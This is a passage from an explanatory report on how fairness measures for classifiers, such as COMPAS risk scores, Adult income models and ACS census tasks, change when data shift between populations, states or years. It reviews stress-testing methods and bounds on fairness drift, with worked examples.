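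### Known defects in the COMPAS data

The outcomes in the COMPAS data contain errors. ProPublica matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and estimated from a sample of 400 cases that 3.75% of the matches were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a larger error in how the journalists selected defendants. They required two years of follow-up for defendants with no new arrest but not for those with one, so the file of 7,214 people wrongly includes 998 recidivists. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Slack and colleagues probably trained their networks on data with the inflated rate, since they followed ProPublica's processing.

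This correction acts much like a prevalence shift. It removes only recidivists, so the share of non-recidivists whom COMPAS labels low risk cannot change, and Barenstein found little change in the error rate among recidivists. If both rates stay fixed, the share of all defendants labeled low risk rises from 54% to about 57%, and the share of those labeled higher risk who reoffend falls from 61% to about 52%. The second share is a predictive value, and Asiaee and Aryan show that predictive values can change substantially under a prevalence shift.

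Even in the corrected file, arrests are not a good measure of crime. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, a 2022 survey, notes that police patrol some places more intensively than others. A classifier with equal true positive rates on these data may therefore have unequal rates when measured against actual reoffending.

 

The survey's point that such classifiers are fair only in terms of what the data record also applies to prior charges. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests on a Black man's record suggested "only that he had been living in New Orleans", while on a white man's record they suggested something serious. A difference between two counties in average prior charges, the feature with the most points in both warning rules, could therefore reflect policing. Heavier policing would also produce more new arrests,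 so altered copies of the data that keep the old outcomes would not represent that case either.

Detention leaves another gap in the data, because police can rearrest someone only if that person is free, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) points out that the data do not clearly show who stayed in jail before trial. Bao and colleagues consider such data a poor fit for benchmarking, but researchers still use them. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes COMPAS among its four benchmark data sets. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses it as a case study, with better reason, because the paper is about criminal justice.

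### Recommended practices on similar data

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether common advice for building fair classifiers, such as leaving out the protected attribute, still works on data that differ slightly from the original. They generated altered data in which features move together.

The researchers began by inferring a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which features influence which. Data alone often cannot settle the direction of every arrow, so several graphs may fit equally well. For each graph, they estimated 1,000 sets of strengths for the arrows, generated artificial records, and discarded those too far from real ones. Linking the features this way made the artificial records more plausible. On the COMPAS data, between 55% and 61% passed the check on average, depending on the algorithm that inferred the graph,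 compared with 10% when the strengths were random.

They then trained classifiers on the artificial data with and without each practice, and searched for pairs of similar data sets on which the practice had different effects. They repeated the search after raising the share of positive outcomes. The table shows the change in the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points, for the two data sets in each pair. A plus sign means the practice widened the gap. The classifiers used logistic regression, which computes a score from a weighted sum of features. The COMPAS results compare racial groups. The Law School results compare men and women in data on 21,791 students, where the outcome is first-year success.

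| Practice | COMPAS | COMPAS, more positives | Law School | Law School, more positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the protected attribute | −2, −12 | +9, −2 | −4, −10 | +3, +1 |
| SelectKBest (keep a set number of top features) | +6, −4 | +8, −1 | +5, −3 | +4, +1 |
| SelectPercentile (keep a top percentage) | +8, −7 | +6, −4 | +6, −2 | +2, −2 |
| SelectFpr (keep features that pass a significance test) | +5, −3 | +8, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

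Leaving out race narrowed the gap in both COMPAS data sets, but when there were more positive outcomes, it widened the gap in one of them by nine points. Leaving out sex in the Law School data went from helping in both data sets to slightly hurting in both. SelectFpr had no visible effect on the Law School data, perhaps because the data have only four features and so many students that all four features would easily pass a significance test.

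Monjezi and colleagues also tested two methods that adjust the decisions of a trained classifier. Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate threshold for each group, was robust in five of 15 combinations of data set and training algorithm, and Calibrated Equalized Odds was robust in two. With logistic regression, Calibrated Equalized Odds widened the gap by 21 points on one COMPAS data set and narrowed it by three on the other. Threshold Optimizer widened the gap on both Law School data sets, by 11 and six points.

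None of these results is a fairness flip, because the classifiers were retrained on each data set. The search also looked for the largest differences, so it shows that a practice can fail on similar data but not how often it does. On the original data, leaving out race narrowed the COMPAS gap by five points, and leaving out sex narrowed the Law School gap by three.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The text reports changes of −13 and +9 points when sex is left out of a set of income data, but the table for logistic regression has −1 and −47. The printed formula for the true positive rate divides by everyone in the group, when it should divide only by the positives. This may be a misprint, but if the software used the same formula, the reported gaps would mix true positive rates with prevalence.

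Monjezi and colleagues describe the rise in positive outcomes as a prior probability shift, another name for prevalence shift. They produced the rise by adding a constant to the probability of a positive outcome given a person's features. When the features influence the outcome, this changes the relationship between the features and the outcome, so it is closer to concept shift.

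## Setting a feature's mean to a chosen value in the Adult income data

The altered COMPAS copies changed every feature at once and by random amounts, so it is hard to tell what changing one average does by itself. A cleaner stress test sets one feature's average to a chosen value and changes the rest of the test data as little as possible. That change can be measured in at least two reasonable ways, which produce quite different test sets. Entropic projection changes only how much each record counts, while Wasserstein projection changes the values in the records and weights them all equally. Researchers have compared the two on Adult, a set of US survey records from 1994 that they use to train classifiers to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

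### Reweighting the records

Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, start from a test set of n records that each have a weight of 1/n. They look for new weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and give a feature x the chosen mean t. Many sets of weights would do this, so they take the set with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equal weights, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

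divergence = Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ)

To minimise it, give each of the two constraints a multiplier (a for the total, ξ for the mean) and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

log(n wᵢ) + 1 − a − ξxᵢ = 0

So log wᵢ is a constant plus ξxᵢ. Since the weights add up to 1, that gives:

wᵢ = exp(ξxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ξxⱼ)

Each extra unit of the feature multiplies a record's weight by the same factor, e^ξ. The weighted mean rises with ξ because its derivative is the weighted variance. Exactly one value of ξ therefore gives the mean t, as long as t lies strictly between the feature's lowest and highest values in the data.

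The effect on fairness is easy to work out by hand when the feature has only two values, yes or no. Suppose 5% of women and 10% of men have capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares). A classifier accepts everyone with gains, plus 5% of the other women and 15% of the other men. We then triple the weight of everyone with gains.

| | Women, original | Women, reweighted | Men, original | Men, reweighted |
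|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gains, accepted | 100 | 300 | 200 | 600 |
| Without gains, accepted | 95 | 95 | 270 | 270 |
| Without gains, rejected | 1,805 | 1,805 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Selection rate | 9.75% | 17.95% | 23.50% | 36.25% |

The disparate impact ratio rises from 0.41 to 0.50, although the classifier has not changed. Among people without gains, it still accepts men three times as often as women. The ratio improves because people with gains, whom the classifier accepts regardless of sex, now make up 19.6% of the sample instead of 7.5%. (Tripling their weight is the entropic projection for that target, with e^ξ = 3.) The demographic parity gap widens from 13.75 to 18.3 points, so the two measures again give opposite results on whether fairness improved. If gains became more common among men only, the ratio would fall to 0.27.

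The selection rates rise here because people the classifier already accepted get more weight, while each person's decision stays the same. In the earlier example with normal scores, shifting the mean changed the selection rates by moving people across the threshold. An auditor therefore needs only a table of features and decisions to do this calculation, without rerunning the classifier.

If the table includes true outcomes, the auditor can also measure equal opportunity, because reweighting doesn't change any record's outcome. Suppose that 60% of the people with gains are high earners, as are 10% of the other women and 25% of the other men, and that the classifier accepts 40% of the high earners without gains in each group. The true positive rates are then 54.4% for women and 52.6% for men before the reweighting, and 69.2% and 66.7% after it, so the equal opportunity gap grows only from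 1.8 to 2.5 points.

This procedure simulates a covariate shift in the strict sense, because the weights depend only on the feature. It would not correctly simulate a change in how people report their gains. The formula that Bachoc and colleagues print for the false positive rate is wrong for testing equalized odds, because it divides by everyone selected instead of everyone whose true outcome is negative.

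### Moving the records

The Wasserstein distance between two data sets is based on the cheapest way of moving the records of one until they match the other. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, measure the cost of a move by its squared length. They prove a general result for many kinds of constraint, but for a mean there is a shorter argument. Suppose record i moves by dᵢ and the mean has to rise by δ. The average cost is:

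average of dᵢ² = δ² + variance of dᵢ

The δ² term is unavoidable, so the mean squared change is smallest when the shifts have no variance. Changing any other feature would increase it without helping to reach the target. The projection therefore adds δ to every record's value for this feature and leaves the other features unchanged. Slack and colleagues also shifted numerical features by a constant, but they drew it at random.

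If a feature has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the two projections give it the same new distribution. Multiplying the normal curve by exp(ξx) and completing the square gives another normal curve with the same spread and a mean of μ + ξσ², which is the same as adding ξσ² to everyone's value. But the projections still treat the other features differently. If people who work long hours also tend to be better educated, reweighting the sample towards long hours raises its average level of education, whereas adding five hours to everyone's week leaves education unchanged.

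### The 2026 experiment

The Adult data describe 48,842 people, about two-thirds of them men. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes used 37 features and split the records at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained gradient boosting, decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes models. They then shifted the test data and ran the trained models on the shifted data.

The experiment used a scale from Bachoc and colleagues to compare features measured in different units. At a stress level of −1, a feature's new mean equals its original 5% quantile, the value that 5% of people fall at or below. At 0 the mean is unchanged, and at +1 it equals the original 95% quantile. The experiment used 21 evenly spaced levels from −1 to +1.

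The share of people whom a model predicted to be high earners rose steadily with average education, and it rose with average age up to about 50. With naive Bayes, capital gain had the largest influence. Large shifts in average age or education, in either direction, changed nearly 10% of individual predictions.

To test fairness, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes shifted average capital gain and computed the disparate impact ratio, which is women's rate divided by men's. Raising the average raised the ratio, even though they added the same amount to everyone's gains. The ratio moved in the same direction as in the worked example, but for a different reason. Here, people's records changed and the models made new decisions about them.

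*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) reports that women in Adult were 0.36 times as likely as men to have a high income. The ratio was 0.25 in the predictions of a logistic regression and 0.32 in those of a random forest. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) reports that the predictions of four types of model, including gradient boosting and a decision tree, were also less equal than the data. A model that starts at about 0.3 would have to more than double its ratio to pass the four-fifths test, so the ratio can rise substantially without a fairness flip.

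Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes used the 2018 method to put a confidence interval around the ratio. The interval is useful because the test set contains only a fifth of the records, and only a third of those are women. On the original data, the 95% interval for the logistic regression ran from 0.21 to 0.30. The interval accounts only for the noise from sampling people, so it can't show whether the shifted data resemble any real population.

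The paper describes the method as a diagnostic tool that exposes weaknesses but does not repair them, which seems the right way to read the result. The curve shows that the measured fairness of these models depends on the population's mean capital gain, so an auditor should check that mean wherever someone plans to use the models. It also shows that a changed sample can make an unfair model look fairer than it is. The method does not search for the most damaging shift among all nearby distributions, so a flat curve for one feature does not guarantee safety.

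### Age and working hours

Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes also compared the two projections using another model, XGBoost (a form of gradient boosting), and 9,769 test records. Both projections showed a strong effect of education. When the records were shifted, the share of predicted high earners peaked at an average age around the middle of working life, whereas reweighting made the share rise with average age without the same peak. The share also rose strongly with average weekly working hours under both projections, and more steeply with reweighting.

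The difference on hours is probably due to other features that are correlated with long hours. Women who work long hours may differ from other women in their education or occupation, and that would affect the disparate impact ratio. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that about seven times as many men as women in Adult work more than 40 hours a week, although there are only twice as many men overall. Reweighting towards long hours therefore also makes the sample more male, and the models predict high incomes for men more often. The change in the sex mix would not by itself affect the ratio, because the ratio uses a separate rate for each sex.

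Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes call the peak in middle age the more realistic result, and it does resemble the way income rises and falls over a career. However, adding 20 years to everyone's age produces 45-year-olds with the jobs, marriages and qualifications of 25-year-olds. Records of people who really are older would better show how a model would behave in a town with an older population. Only about 8% of people in Adult are 60 or over, so a reweighted sample with a very high average age would depend on a small number of records.

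In their own experiment on Adult, Bachoc and colleagues found that three reweighted models stopped associating greater age with higher income beyond a stress level of about 0.25. They say this corresponds to an age of 34. That cannot be the average age of the reweighted sample, because the average is 38.6 in the full data and a positive stress level raises it.

### Impossible people and missing people

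Jean-Michel Loubes co-wrote both papers, which criticize each other's methods. Bachoc and colleagues object to raising a feature step by step in artificial records, because this ignores correlations and can create outliers. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes reply, in effect, that reweighting only reuses people already in the data, while changing the records' values creates new records and so allows a wider range of scenarios. Both objections are sound, and the Adult data illustrate both.

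Subtracting a constant from every age creates impossible people here, as it did in the COMPAS copies. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* gives 19 as the 5% quantile for age, so the lowest stress level subtracts almost 20 years from everyone's age and makes a 17-year-old about minus three. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes say that a small Wasserstein distance keeps the altered data realistic, but the distance measures only how far records move, not whether a person could have the resulting values. At this stress level, the distance is not small either.

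The people who compiled Adult kept only respondents who were over 16, had an income above $100 and worked at least one hour a week. Reweighting cannot add unemployed people to this sample, so it cannot show how a model would treat applicants who lost their jobs in a recession.

Unequal weights also make the estimates noisier. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the worked example, tripling the weight of 100 women out of 2,000 gives 2,200² / 2,800, or about 1,730. The loss is small here, but nearly all the weight falls on a few records as the target mean approaches the highest value in the data.

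Moving the records also leaves them without true outcomes. If someone's recorded education rises by three years, the data do not show whether that person would then have earned more than $50,000. Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes accept that they cannot compute accuracy or any error rate on the shifted data. The equal opportunity gap cannot be computed either, so their fairness result concerns only demographic parity. Keeping the old outcomes, as in the COMPAS experiment, would make sense only if the shift represented a change in how education is recorded.

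Some models also need standardised inputs, with each feature's mean subtracted. If the software recalculates that mean on the shifted data, the subtraction cancels the shift. For this kind of reason, Laurindo Monteiro and Loubes chose models insensitive to the scale of the features.

### Features that are mostly zero

Capital gain, the feature behind the fairness result, is poorly suited to a uniform shift. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that 44,807 of the 48,842 records (92%) have a capital gain of zero. The mean is $1,079 because the other 8% average about $13,000. If a rising stock market increased the mean by $1,000, most people would probably still have no gains and those who owned shares would have much larger ones, whereas the Wasserstein projection adds $1,000 to every record.

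A model can respond abruptly when the same amount is added to everyone's capital gains. Suppose a decision tree splits at a gain of $3,000. If $2,900 is added to every record, people who had no gains stay below the split, but another $200 moves all of them above it. The disparate impact ratio after such a jump is calculated for a population in which everyone has capital gains. The increase in the women-to-men ratio is therefore good evidence that the models rely on this feature, but weak evidence about what would happen to fairness if real gains went up.

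Reweighting handles the zeros better, but the exponential formula distorts the data in a different way. The survey recorded very large gains as $99,999. If ξ is set so that someone with a $99,999 gain counts ten times as much as someone with no gains, someone with a $5,000 gain counts only 1.12 times as much. Most of the increase in the average then comes from a few very wealthy people. The worked example avoided this by reweighting on whether people had any gains, and an auditor could do the same with the real data.

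The stress scale fails for capital losses. About 95.3% of people in Adult have none, so the 95% quantile is zero, below the average loss of $87.50. Taken literally, stress levels of +1 and −1 therefore both lower the average to zero. Reweighting cannot reach that target exactly, because zero is the lowest value in the data.

In *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022) propose setting quantiles instead of means. They object that the size of a shift in a mean is a subjective choice, whereas people who run stress tests often already have a quantile in mind. In one of their examples, economists expect the median wage to fall from $2,000 to $1,800 and want to know whether they can still trust a model. They use the Wasserstein distance, so the altered data can include values that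 nobody in the original data had. An auditor could raise the 95% quantile of capital gains, and the smallest change in Wasserstein distance that does this would alter the values of only some people near the top and leave all the zeros in place.

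## US census income classifiers moved between states and years

Altering a test set shows how a classifier responds to a change, but not whether any real population has changed in that way. The US Census Bureau runs surveys that ask the same questions in every state every year, so a researcher can train a classifier on Californians and run it unchanged on Texans, or train it on one year's answers and run it on a later year's. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) turned one of these surveys, the American Community Survey (ACS), into a set of standard tasks for such experiments. The ACS goes to about 3.5 million households a year, and federal law requires them to answer.

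### The problem with Adult

More than 300 fairness papers had used the Adult data by 2021. Ding and colleagues objected mainly to its $50,000 income threshold. In 1994, when the median income was $26,000, that threshold was at the 76th percentile nationally, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A classifier that predicts an income below the threshold for nearly every woman is therefore right about most of them. Logistic regression was 85% accurate on Adult overall, but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. Higher accuracy for these groups is unusual, since models often do worse on disadvantaged groups.

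The researchers traced Adult to its source survey, rebuilt a close match of 49,531 records with exact incomes, and varied the threshold for a high income from $6,000 to about $70,000. The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap varied substantially with the threshold. Making a model fair by either measure reduced accuracy much more when the threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. Fairness results on Adult, including the stress tests on capital gains, may therefore not hold for another definition of a high income.

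The replacement has five tasks. The table shows each task's size in the 2018 data, the accuracy of always predicting the more common answer, and the accuracy of gradient boosting.

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Features | Records | Commoner answer | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Income above $50,000 | 10 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public coverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 19 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
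| Mobility | Same address as a year ago, among young adults | 21 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Employment | Has a job | 17 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Travel time | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Each task comes in 255 versions, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace the Adult dataset, although users can change the threshold in the software.

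### One state's model in the other 49

For the income task, Ding and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 80% of one state's 2018 records. They tested it on the remaining 20% and on the other 49 states, with groups defined by race. They then repeated the test after post-processing the model, which gives each group its own threshold so that selection rates match in the training state.

Accuracy and the demographic parity gap both varied substantially across test states, and either could improve or worsen. A model that the researchers had adjusted to satisfy parity in one state could fail to satisfy it in another. They repeated the experiment for equal opportunity and again described the results as unpredictable.

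The adjusted model is fragile because the adjustment is large. Nationally, the unadjusted model's selection rate was 17.7 percentage points higher for White people than for Black people. Post-processing cut this gap to 0.3 points by using thresholds fitted to the scores in the training data. If one group's scores are distributed differently around its threshold in another state, part of the gap can return.

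Post-processing each state separately, instead of the whole country at once, raised national accuracy from 79.2% to 80.2%. The combined gap was −0.6 points, slightly in favour of Black people. Parity inside every state doesn't guarantee parity in the country, because the groups live in different places. If a model selects 40% of both groups in one state and 30% of both in another, the group with the larger share of its members in the first state has the higher selection rate overall. The reverse problem is more worrying for an auditor, since a national gap of 0.3 points could hide sizeable gaps in individual states that cancel out.

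Some of the variation between states must also be noise. If a state's test set has only 100 Black workers and the model selects 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their selection rate is about 21% to 39%.

### A 2014 model in later years

Time made much less difference than geography. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy on the income task fell slightly, but the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps stayed essentially constant, with or without a fairness intervention. The demographic parity gap was just as stable on the other four tasks.

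The researchers do not explain why this happens. One likely reason is that the national workforce changes slowly while the income threshold stays fixed at $50,000. About 24% of people earned more than that in 1994, compared with about 37% of the people in the 2018 income data. At that pace, the share would rise by roughly two points in four years. If pay rises but people's recorded jobs, hours and education stay the same, the classifier makes the same decisions, so its selection rates cannot change. Its accuracy falls because more of the people it rejects now earn over $50,000. This is concept shift, and it fits what happened to demographic parity here. The true positive rates could still change, but they would tend to fall in both groups together.

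The stability may also be specific to those years. The US economy grew steadily from 2014 to 2018, so the result is weak evidence about how the classifiers would behave in a recession, when some groups lose jobs and working hours much faster than others.

### What changes between states and over time

Chen and colleagues used the same income task to test mathematical limits on how far fairness can drift. They report 1,599,229 records, but Ding and colleagues give the same count for 2018 alone, so all five years together probably contain several times as many. Chen and colleagues used the task's 10 features and compared women with men. They trained linear classifiers with one threshold for women and another for men, and varied both thresholds over a wide range. They then tested each state's classifiers on other states' data from the same year, and its 2014 classifiers on its own 2018 data.

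In one example, a 2014 classifier had a wider demographic parity gap and lower accuracy in 2018. This is consistent with the stable national results, which compared racial groups and pooled data from the whole country. A single state has fewer records and can change faster.

The limits depend on the type of shift, so Chen and colleagues used a statistical test to score how much each variable differed between two data sets. Between states, race scored 0.255, working hours and sex 0.036 each, and class of worker (private employee, government employee, self-employed and so on) 0.027. The outcome, whether income exceeded $50,000, scored 0.00013. Between years, the outcome scored 0.1 and every feature scored less than 0.01. They therefore treated moves between states as approximate covariate shift and moves between years as approximate prevalence shift.

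Both labels are debatable. Covariate shift requires that people with the same record be equally likely to earn over $50,000 in either state. But the same job often pays more in one state than in another, so the very low score for the outcome is surprising. Over time, either a prevalence shift or a general rise in pay would produce a high score for the outcome.

### A limit based on how common each record is

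Take one group and a fixed classifier. Let D be 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and let b be the group's selection rate in the source data. For each possible record, let r be its density ratio, meaning how common the record is in the target data divided by how common it is in the source data. If a type of record becomes twice as common, its r is 2. Weighting the source records by r gives the target distribution, so, with all averages taken over the source data:

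new selection rate − b = average of D × r − average of D = average of D × (r − 1)

The average of r is 1 because both distributions add up to 1, so the right-hand side is the covariance of D and r. The selection rate therefore rises only if the classifier disproportionately accepts the records that become more common.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance cannot be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of a yes/no decision is b(1 − b), so:

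|change in selection rate| ≤ √(b(1 − b) × variance of r)

In the worst case the two groups' rates move apart, and the demographic parity gap grows by the sum of their limits:

new gap ≤ old gap + √(b_A(1 − b_A) × variance of r_A) + √(b_B(1 − b_B) × variance of r_B)

Chen and colleagues define the gap as a sum over all pairs of groups, which could be read as counting each pair twice, once as A with B and once as B with A. Their proof, like the formula here, uses a single difference between the two groups.

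This result is presented as a limit for covariate shift, but its derivation doesn't use the true outcome. It therefore holds for any change in the data, provided that r exists, even if the differences between states don't count as covariate shift.

Group B in the earlier example with normal scores had a selection rate of 0.198. If its scores fall by 0.1 standard deviations, the variance of r is e^0.01 − 1, or 0.01005, and the limit is:

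√(0.198 × 0.802 × 0.01005) = 0.040

The limit is 4.0 points, and the true change is 2.7. For small shifts in normally distributed scores, the true change is at most about 80% of the limit, a share it reaches when the classifier selects half the group. At a selection rate of 3.2%, the true change is about 40% of the limit.

The limit can be much further from the true change than that. Suppose group A's scores also fall by 0.1. The formula then allows the gap to grow by 8.3 points, but the gap narrows from 4.4 points to 4.1 because both selection rates fall by similar amounts. Irrelevant features also loosen the limit. If ten independent features each fall by 0.1 standard deviations in group B and the classifier uses only one of them, the true change is still 2.7 points, but the variance of r across complete records rises to e^0.1 − 1, or 0.105, which raises the limit to 12.9 points.

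An auditor who has the target records can measure demographic parity without this limit, by running the classifier on them and comparing selection rates. The formula is useful before target data are available, if someone can say how much the new population might plausibly differ.

Published averages are not enough to say that. The change in a feature's mean is the covariance of the feature and r, so the same inequality gives:

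|change in mean| ≤ standard deviation of the feature × standard deviation of r

If a mean has moved by 0.1 standard deviations, the standard deviation of r must be at least 0.1, but it could be far larger. For example, if a group's normally distributed scores keep the same mean while their standard deviation grows by half, the variance of r is infinite and the formula sets no limit.

Chen and colleagues also apply the formula to people who improve their records in response to a classifier. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Everyone within 0.1 below the threshold tries to cross it, with a chance of success that falls steadily from 100% at the threshold to zero at 0.4. Half of these people succeed, so the selection rate rises by five points. The variance of r is two-thirds of 0.1, and the limit is √(0.25 × 0.067), or 12.9 points. The version printed in the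 paper leaves out the square root and would give 1.7 points, which is less than the true change.

### A limit based on prevalence

The limit for a prevalence shift follows directly from the earlier straight-line formula, whose slope is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. For two groups:

new gap ≤ old gap + |TPR_A − FPR_A| × |change in π_A| + |TPR_B − FPR_B| × |change in π_B|

If prevalence changes by three points in each group, a perfect classifier's gap can grow by up to six points, and a less accurate classifier's gap by less. This trade-off is hardly a reason to prefer a worse classifier, since a perfect classifier's gap changes only when the groups' true outcomes do.

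This limit is easier to use than the first. It needs the classifier's error rates from the source data and the prevalence in each group, which official statistics may report even where individual records are unavailable. It can still be very loose, again because it doesn't account for direction. Suppose the share of high earners rises by two points in both groups and the slopes are 0.6 and 0.5. The limit allows the gap to grow by 2.2 points, but it changes by only 0.2.

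Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where people in each group gradually adopted whichever behaviour had produced better results. The limit was close to the simulated change when the two groups' selection rates moved in opposite directions, but too high when they moved in the same direction.

### How the limits performed on the census data

For moves between states, the limit on demographic parity was useful only for some pairs of thresholds. For moves from 2014 to 2018, the limit based on prevalence was higher than the real change in the gap but of the same order of magnitude. That is respectable for a worst-case formula, but an auditor with a tolerance of five points could not approve a classifier based on a limit several times larger than the real change.

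Equal opportunity needs separate treatment. A prevalence shift leaves it alone, but under covariate shift the true positive rate becomes a ratio in which r appears twice. If p is the chance that a person with a given record is positive:

true positive rate = average of (D × p × r) / average of (p × r)

Here the covariate shift assumption does matter, because p has to be the same in both data sets. Chen and colleagues treat distributions as vectors and measure the angles between them to find a limit, which they concede is not easy to interpret. When classifiers were moved between states, this limit was above the real gaps and was closer to them for accurate classifiers.

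Together, the comparisons show that the formulas are informative, but not that one could certify a real income classifier for use in another state.

### Equal opportunity outside California

Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, later measured how far equal opportunity drifts between states. They trained models for the income task on California data using ten versions of fair training, with four groups defined by race and sex, and set each model's equal opportunity gap on the training data to two points. When they tested the models on all 50 states, the average gap was 5.1, 6.5, 11.3 and 13.5 points for four earlier methods, and between 3.5 and 4.7 points for six variants of their own method.

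A common approach adds a penalty during training for any statistical dependence between predictions and group. Their method instead penalises the worst dependence possible within a chosen distance of that in the training data. For the variant with the smallest average gap, this amounts to adding a multiple of the penalty's square root to the penalty. The square root matters most when the penalty is already small, so training keeps pushing towards equality after the ordinary penalty has almost vanished. Compared with the best earlier method, this variant reduced the average gap from 5.1 to 3.5 points and average accuracy from 70.2% to 69.7%.

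With a tolerance of five points, all ten models would pass on their own training data, but four would fail on average across the states. Some of the increase in unfairness could come from ordinary overfitting rather than geography, because the comparison is between training records and new ones. Overfitting would also show up among new Californians. An average over 50 states also doesn't show how unfair a model is in the worst state.

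In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in California, Texas, Utah and Virginia, using three versions of their method and a partly different set of earlier methods, and tested them in all 50 states. They chose Utah because it had the largest equal opportunity gap before any intervention, and Virginia because it had the smallest. Models trained in Utah were fairer in other states than models trained in Virginia. A plausible explanation is that a fairness penalty has little to correct in a state where the gap is already small, so the model doesn't learn to avoid the gaps that occur in other states. If so, a small gap in the training state is weak evidence that a model will be fair elsewhere.

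*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) reports results for individual states. Dentcheva and Tian used the public coverage task, trained each classifier on 20,000 Californians, tested it on 5,000 people from each of eight states, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the average ratio of the lowest true positive rate to the highest among five racial groups. The plain classifier has no fairness intervention, and the constrained one uses a standard method that enforces equal opportunity during training. The last column shows results for Dentcheva and Tian's own method, which penalises differences in the groups' classification errors.

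| Test state | Plain | Constrained | Dentcheva and Tian |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Arizona | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Florida | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Georgia | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Illinois | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Massachusetts | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| New York | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Texas | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The standard constraint raised the ratio in California, where it was fitted, and in Arizona. It made no real difference in Florida or Illinois, and it made the classifier less equal in the other four states, lowering the ratio by seven points in Massachusetts. So a constraint that works where it was fitted can do harm elsewhere, which a test on California data alone would not reveal. Dentcheva and Tian's method did better than both the standard constraint and the plain classifier in every state. With a pass mark of 0.8, which they don't use, it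 would pass in seven states and narrowly fail in Florida.

Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.13. The ratio is also biased downward. Chance differences between the five groups lower the lowest rate and raise the highest, so the ratio would average below 1 even if the true rates were equal. This bias is larger where some groups are small, so differences between states may partly reflect the size of the smallest group in each sample.

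The results by sex show how strong this effect can be. For the plain classifier, a test at the 5% level rejected equal true positive rates in only 6.5% of 800 comparisons, little more than chance would produce. Yet the average ratio across the eight states was between 0.93 and 0.97 for every method, which on its own would suggest a small but persistent inequality. Public coverage is much less common in Florida, Georgia and Texas than in the other five states, and the ratio by sex hardly changed there. This agrees with the theory that prevalence shifts do not affect equal opportunity, although a small change could easily go undetected in samples of this size.

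### How large real shifts in averages are

None of these experiments isolates a mean shift. When a model moves from California to Texas, the racial mix, the industries, the pay for a given job and the share of high earners all change at once, along with the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. Chen and colleagues note that combining their two limits for such mixtures requires more information about the distributions in between. The transfer results are good evidence that real changes in data alter fairness, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from changes in feature means.

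The size of the shifts is unclear because neither Ding and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues publish the average age, hours worked or education in each state or year. The scores from Chen and colleagues' test rank the variables but don't convert into years or hours.

The nearest published figures are in *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026), which compares two groups in ACS records from California and Texas. The smaller group made up 6.6% of the sample in California and 10.6% in Texas. If membership in that group is a yes/no feature, its mean differs between the states by about 0.16 standard deviations.

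That is about ten times the shift in the mean score that broke the four-fifths rule in the worked example, but its effect on the score depends on the feature's weight. It is also a demographic shift, so by itself it would not change the fairness gaps between these two groups, although it could change the gaps between women and men.

Average incomes were also lower in Texas than in California for both groups, at $58,539 for the larger group and $42,092 for the smaller. The classifier in the income task predicts income, so these averages show how outcomes differ between the states, not how the classifier's inputs differ. A fairness constraint left 34% of the original disparity in place in California and 36% in Texas, although the dollar amounts differed. The researchers trained a new model in each state, so these results don't show what happens when a model trained in one state is used in the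 other.

The individual ACS records are public, so researchers could directly measure how much shifts in averages change the demographic parity gap. They could reweight the California records until the average age, hours and education of each sex matched those in Texas, then compare the resulting gap with the gap in the real Texas records. If the two were close, a court or employer could reasonably forecast the gap in a new population from published averages alone. Otherwise, it would need individual records from that population.

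## Home-equity credit data, sampling noise and worst-case audits

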